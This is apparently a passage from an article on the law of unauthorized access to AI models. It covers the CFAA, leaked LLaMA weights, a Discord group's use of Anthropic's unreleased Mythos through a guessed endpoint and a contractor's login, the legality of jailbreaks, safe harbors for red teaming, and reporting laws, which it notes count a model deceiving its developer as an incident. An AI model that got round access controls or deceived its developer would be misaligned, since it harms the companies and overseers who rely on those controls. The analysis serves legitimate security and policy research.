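The closest legal precedent for a guessed endpoint is *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer*, a case involving the first iPad. Judge Chagares (2014) set out the undisputed facts. To save iPad owners some typing, AT&T's site filled in a customer's email address on the login page if the web address included the long serial number of that customer's SIM card. Daniel Spitler noticed this in 2010, changed one digit of the number, and saw a stranger's email address.

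Spitler wrote a program to try numbers automatically, and Andrew Auernheimer, whom he knew only from chat rooms, helped him improve it. It collected 114,000 email addresses in three days. While it was still running, Auernheimer emailed journalists about it. Some of them contacted AT&T, which fixed the flaw immediately. Auernheimer also gave the whole list to a reporter at Gawker, a news site, which published redacted images of a few entries.

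A jury convicted Auernheimer of identity fraud and of conspiring to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer misuse. The judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In April 2014, an appeals court vacated the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong place. They had brought the case in New Jersey, but Spitler was in California, Auernheimer was in Arkansas, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. About 4% of the email addresses belonged to people in New Jersey, but the court did not think that was enough to justify holding the trial there.

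The court therefore never decided whether guessing web addresses is a crime. It came closest in a footnote about New Jersey's computer crime law, which required prosecutors to show that someone had got past a password or similar barrier. The court said there was no evidence of that, because the program had collected information "that AT&T unintentionally published", but it left the question open. Spitler also had to disguise his browser as an iPad's before the site would respond, and a less sympathetic court might call that a barrier.

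Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF, which helped represent Auernheimer, said the prosecution had presented "real threats to security research". The decision overturned the conviction, but part of the threat remained because prosecutors could bring a similar case in the right state.

The people who reached OpenAI's o1 by changing a web address did something very similar to Spitler's first step, though they didn't collect anyone's data. The Mythos group is in a weaker position because it also used a contractor's login.

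### Computer-misuse law since 2021

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court narrowed the second part. A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court ruled 6 to 3 that people do not violate the act by misusing information they were entitled to obtain.

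Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. The Court did not settle what counts as a gate. In one footnote, as Lawfare points out, it suggests that the answer may depend on authentication, such as a password. In another, it leaves open whether a contract or policy could also be a gate. The EFF thinks the rest of the opinion makes it hard for a company to create a gate just by wording its terms of service cleverly.

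A year later, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. The policy also bars prosecutors from charging someone merely for breaking the terms of a service that anyone can sign up for.

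The policy offers limited protection. It creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil lawsuits. The word "solely" is also a problem for hobbyists. Someone who tries an address out of curiosity, gets in and reports it the same day has helped the company, but did not go in solely to test its security. The definition covers security flaws, so it is unclear whether it protects someone studying a model's bias or its tendency to give dangerous advice.

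### Downloading leaked weights

Someone who downloads a leaked model from a torrent gets it from other people's computers, so the CFAA has little bearing on the download. Shawn Presser, however, downloaded LLaMA from Meta's own servers, using a link that Meta had issued to someone else. A court could treat that link as a kind of password, or it could decide that a link that works for anyone does not restrict access.

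The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) says that whether copyright covers model weights "has not been conclusively determined", so a company may not be able to use it to stop copying. US copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the numbers in a weight file automatically. A company could argue that its staff chose the data and the design, but those choices do not determine any particular number. GitHub acted on Meta's copyright notice about LLaMA, but a website's response to a notice does not show how a court would rule.

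Trade-secret law fits better at first. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can also apply to people who obtain a secret knowing that someone else took it improperly. But information stops being secret once enough people have it. In 2004, a California appeals court refused to keep blocking a man from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A company whose weights leak may therefore have a good claim against the leaker and the first people to pass the file on, but almost none against someone who downloads it a month later.

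LLaMA's license bound the researchers who accepted it, but probably not people who never agreed to it.

### Using a guessed endpoint with a contractor's login

Guessing the address is the least serious part of this case, because a page that anyone can open without logging in arguably has no restriction on access. A federal appeals court reasoned along these lines in 2022 when it let a company keep collecting public LinkedIn profiles. A login, however, restricts access by almost any definition.

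The contractor's permission probably doesn't help the friends. In 2016, the same appeals court, which covers California, upheld the conviction of David Nosal, a former recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's login with her consent. The court held that only the company could authorize them. It stressed that the company had explicitly revoked Nosal's access. Anthropic had never given the Mythos group any access to revoke, but that difference hardly helps the group. The Justice Department's policy similarly depends on whether anyone "with the authority to grant such authorization" had done so.

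The contractor's own position is less clear and depends on how Anthropic had set up the account. If the login was supposed to open Mythos, the contractor was authorized to use it, and doing so for fun was a breach of contract but probably not a crime under *Van Buren*. If the login opened Mythos only because nobody had restricted it, a defense lawyer could argue that the contractor was still authorized, though by mistake. The policy requires a barrier in code or configuration, not just in a contract, but it also says that the barrier does not have to work and that even a failed one can show the defendant knew to stay out. The Next Web later reported, of what appears to be the same episode, that contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key. If so, they would have a much harder time claiming that they were authorized.

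A risk to national security and the abuse of a position of trust, two factors prosecutors must weigh, would count against the group. The lack of any known harm would count in its favor. As of early December 2026, no prosecution is publicly known. Anthropic could also sue, since the CFAA allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000, and investigating a break-in can easily cost more than that.

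Trade-secret law matters less here because the group never received the weights. Its use of the Mercor data is a bigger legal risk, because the group presumably knew that hackers had stolen the data.

### Jailbreaking a public model

A jailbreaker with an ordinary account breaks only the terms of use, and the Justice Department's policy rules out CFAA charges for that alone. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

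Jailbreakers face more legal risk after a ban. The Justice Department treats people as unauthorized once a company has clearly told them to stay away, for example in a letter they received and understood. Someone who opens a second account after such a letter takes a much bigger risk than someone whose account an automatic filter has suspended. The model's output can also be illegal in itself, especially if it is an image, whatever the jailbreaker's purpose.

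A separate law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress denied it on the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation, largely because the office thought the researchers didn't need one. The office found that a jailbreak prompt does not appear to circumvent anything, since the system processes it like any other prompt. It also noted that most district courts do not regard using valid credentials without permission as circumvention. Breaking into a login system, however, would count as circumvention.

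The office also concluded that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' main problem, since companies control the systems and can shut them out. It added that it was finding only that section 1201 did not cover the conduct, not approving of it. Another federal agency that advised on the decision thought certain prompts could count as circumvention, so a court might also disagree with the office. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning but notes that researchers still have no clear safe harbor. The next round of exemptions is under way, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

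| Case | Fairly settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading leaked weights | An approved recipient who shares the file breaks the license | Whether copyright covers weights; when a leaked file stops being a trade secret |
| Guessed endpoint with a contractor's login | The company, not the contractor, decides who may use the model | Whether guessing an address is a crime if there is no login; whether an account that opens too much counts as permission |
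| Jailbreaking a public model | The company can close the account; prosecutors will not charge a breach of terms alone | Whether a breach of terms could support a civil claim under the CFAA |

These are US rules. A hobbyist elsewhere may face stricter ones at home as well as a lawsuit in the United States.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies should remove much of this uncertainty themselves. They reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in AI models. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist whom Midjourney banned repeatedly after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted characters.

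Their evidence that such bans discourage other people comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, this leaves out anyone who gave up on the research altogether, so it can't show how much research the bans prevented.

Under one proposal, AI companies would make two promises to good-faith researchers. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules and would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The second is a technical safe harbor, in which the company would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, delete any they came across, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

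Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to judge for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which would let a company withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. A company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution, although prosecutors would find it hard to show that access was unauthorized if the company had authorized it in writing.

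More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though it credited three companies with partial steps. It argued that lawmakers should require protection if companies would not provide it.

| Company | What it offers | Limits |
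|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbor that includes research on model issues and some academic safety research (as of 2025) | Ambiguous scope |
| Anthropic | A promise not to sue people who follow its security bounty rules (2026), and separate jailbreak bounties | The security rules exclude jailbreaks, and Anthropic judges who followed them |
| Cohere | Permission for stress testing and adversarial attacks (as of 2025) | No explicit legal promise |

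In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* says it also covers people who study safety and unexpected behavior. That coverage addresses the gap in the Justice Department's definition. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not name any AI developer that has adopted the terms.

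### Protecting people who entered without permission

None of these proposals would have covered the Mythos group. Longpre and colleagues limited theirs to publicly released systems, and there are good reasons to be wary of extending it to unreleased ones.

If a company promised in advance to forgive intruders who meant well, every intruder who was caught would claim to have meant well. The company would still have to investigate each of them as a possible spy to find out what they had done. It also could not promise much on other people's behalf. HackerOne's terms apply only to systems that the company owns or controls, so Anthropic could not have forgiven the use of Mercor's stolen data or a contractor's breach of duty to an employer. If a company is withholding a model because it could help attackers, each additional person who gets in adds risk, however well they behave.

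Longpre and colleagues answer the first objection by making protection depend on what people did rather than on what they say they intended. A company can check its logs to see whether someone sent one request or a thousand. This works well for a person who stumbles on an open endpoint, sends a single harmless request and reports it within a day. The company loses very little by protecting that person, and doing so might persuade someone to report who would otherwise say nothing. This reasoning does not justify protecting people who keep using the model, because they are no longer showing the company anything new.

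Companies that offer no protection can try to identify members of a leak community through the courts. *GTA 6 leak hunt could expose data* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how the game publisher Take-Two subpoenaed Discord and Microsoft in August 2026, after someone leaked footage of an unreleased game. Take-Two wanted internet addresses, phone numbers and other data about members of three Discord servers, potentially including thousands of people with no known connection to the leak. An AI company could do the same. It might find the leaker, but it would also discourage everyone else on the server from reporting flaws, because they would learn to avoid attracting the company's attention.

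### What companies have to report

Companies have duties too, but the main AI safety laws say little about an outsider who uses a hosted model without permission.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. As enacted, it covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft, only if death or injury results. The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Mythos group did not reach the weights and is not known to have hurt anyone, so the law would not have required Anthropic to report the incident.

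New York came closer to covering such a case. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that listed unauthorized use of a model as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Before signing the act that December, the governor negotiated amendments that made it much more like California's law but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027.

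The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, covers security more broadly. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the code gives the theft of weights as an example. Whether two weeks of building websites on a contractor's account would count as "serious" is a matter of judgment.

| | Stolen weights | Unauthorized use of a hosted model | Deadline |
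|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if death or injury results | Not by itself | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Apparently not by itself | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Only if it amounts to a serious breach | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |

Requiring a report for every misused login would make little sense, because thieves constantly steal keys to ordinary chatbots and officials would learn almost nothing from the reports. A rule limited to models that a company has withheld as too dangerous would produce only a few reports, all of them important. AI companies may not object much, since OpenAI asked California for more regulation in August 2026 after its own security incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

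### Foreign nationals and the June 2026 export order

For 18 days in June 2026, a user's nationality could also make access to a model unlawful. The Commerce Department's order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has never been published, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 export law. That law lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered all foreign nationals.

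Export law usually concerns the transfer of goods or technology, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to the mere use of a model, and says the order raises questions about whether the government has that power. No court ruled on the order before the government lifted it.

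The order did not apply to the Discord group's access in April, but a similar one would change the legal position of such a group. Members of a chat server often don't know one another's names or nationalities. If one of them shared a login with a foreign member, the company might have unknowingly supplied a controlled model without a license, and US export law allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations. It is less clear whether the member who shared the login would also be liable, since the letter was addressed to Anthropic. A foreign researcher could not lawfully have used the model to check the reported jailbreak during those weeks.

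### A gray-hat code applied to the Mythos group

When security researchers find a way into a system, most of the norms they follow can be summarized in four rules: they should stop once they have proved access, take nothing, report promptly, and not share how they got in.

| | Mythos group | Auernheimer and Spitler | Hacktron at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped once access was proved | No; used the model for about two weeks | No; collected 114,000 addresses | Yes; after one code change |
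| Took nothing | Took no weights, but used the model and relied on stolen data | No; kept the list | Obtained login tokens to prove the flaw |
| Reported promptly to the company | No; a member talked to a journalist | No; told journalists, some of whom told AT&T | Reported it to OpenAI |
| Did not share | Shared within the group; not known to have gone further | Gave the list to a reporter | Not known to have shared it |

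The Mythos group clearly broke the first and third rules. It did better on the fourth, although the contractor had already broken that rule by letting friends in. Nobody is known to have sold the login or posted it publicly, and that restraint is probably the main reason the episode stayed small.

Hacktron did not follow the code perfectly either, since under a stricter reading it should have stopped at the forum's server. This was acceptable because OpenAI had invited people to test its systems, and the people who found the flaw reported it to OpenAI.

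Following the code does not make an intrusion legal. As Chagares noted in the Auernheimer case, the offense is complete even if the intruder "never looks at the information and immediately destroys it". Following the code does provide evidence of good faith, which matters to prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges and companies deciding whether to sue. But the Department of Justice has warned that calling something research is "not a free pass". A single request followed by an email to the company's security team would support a claim of good faith, whereas two weeks of regular use would undermine it.
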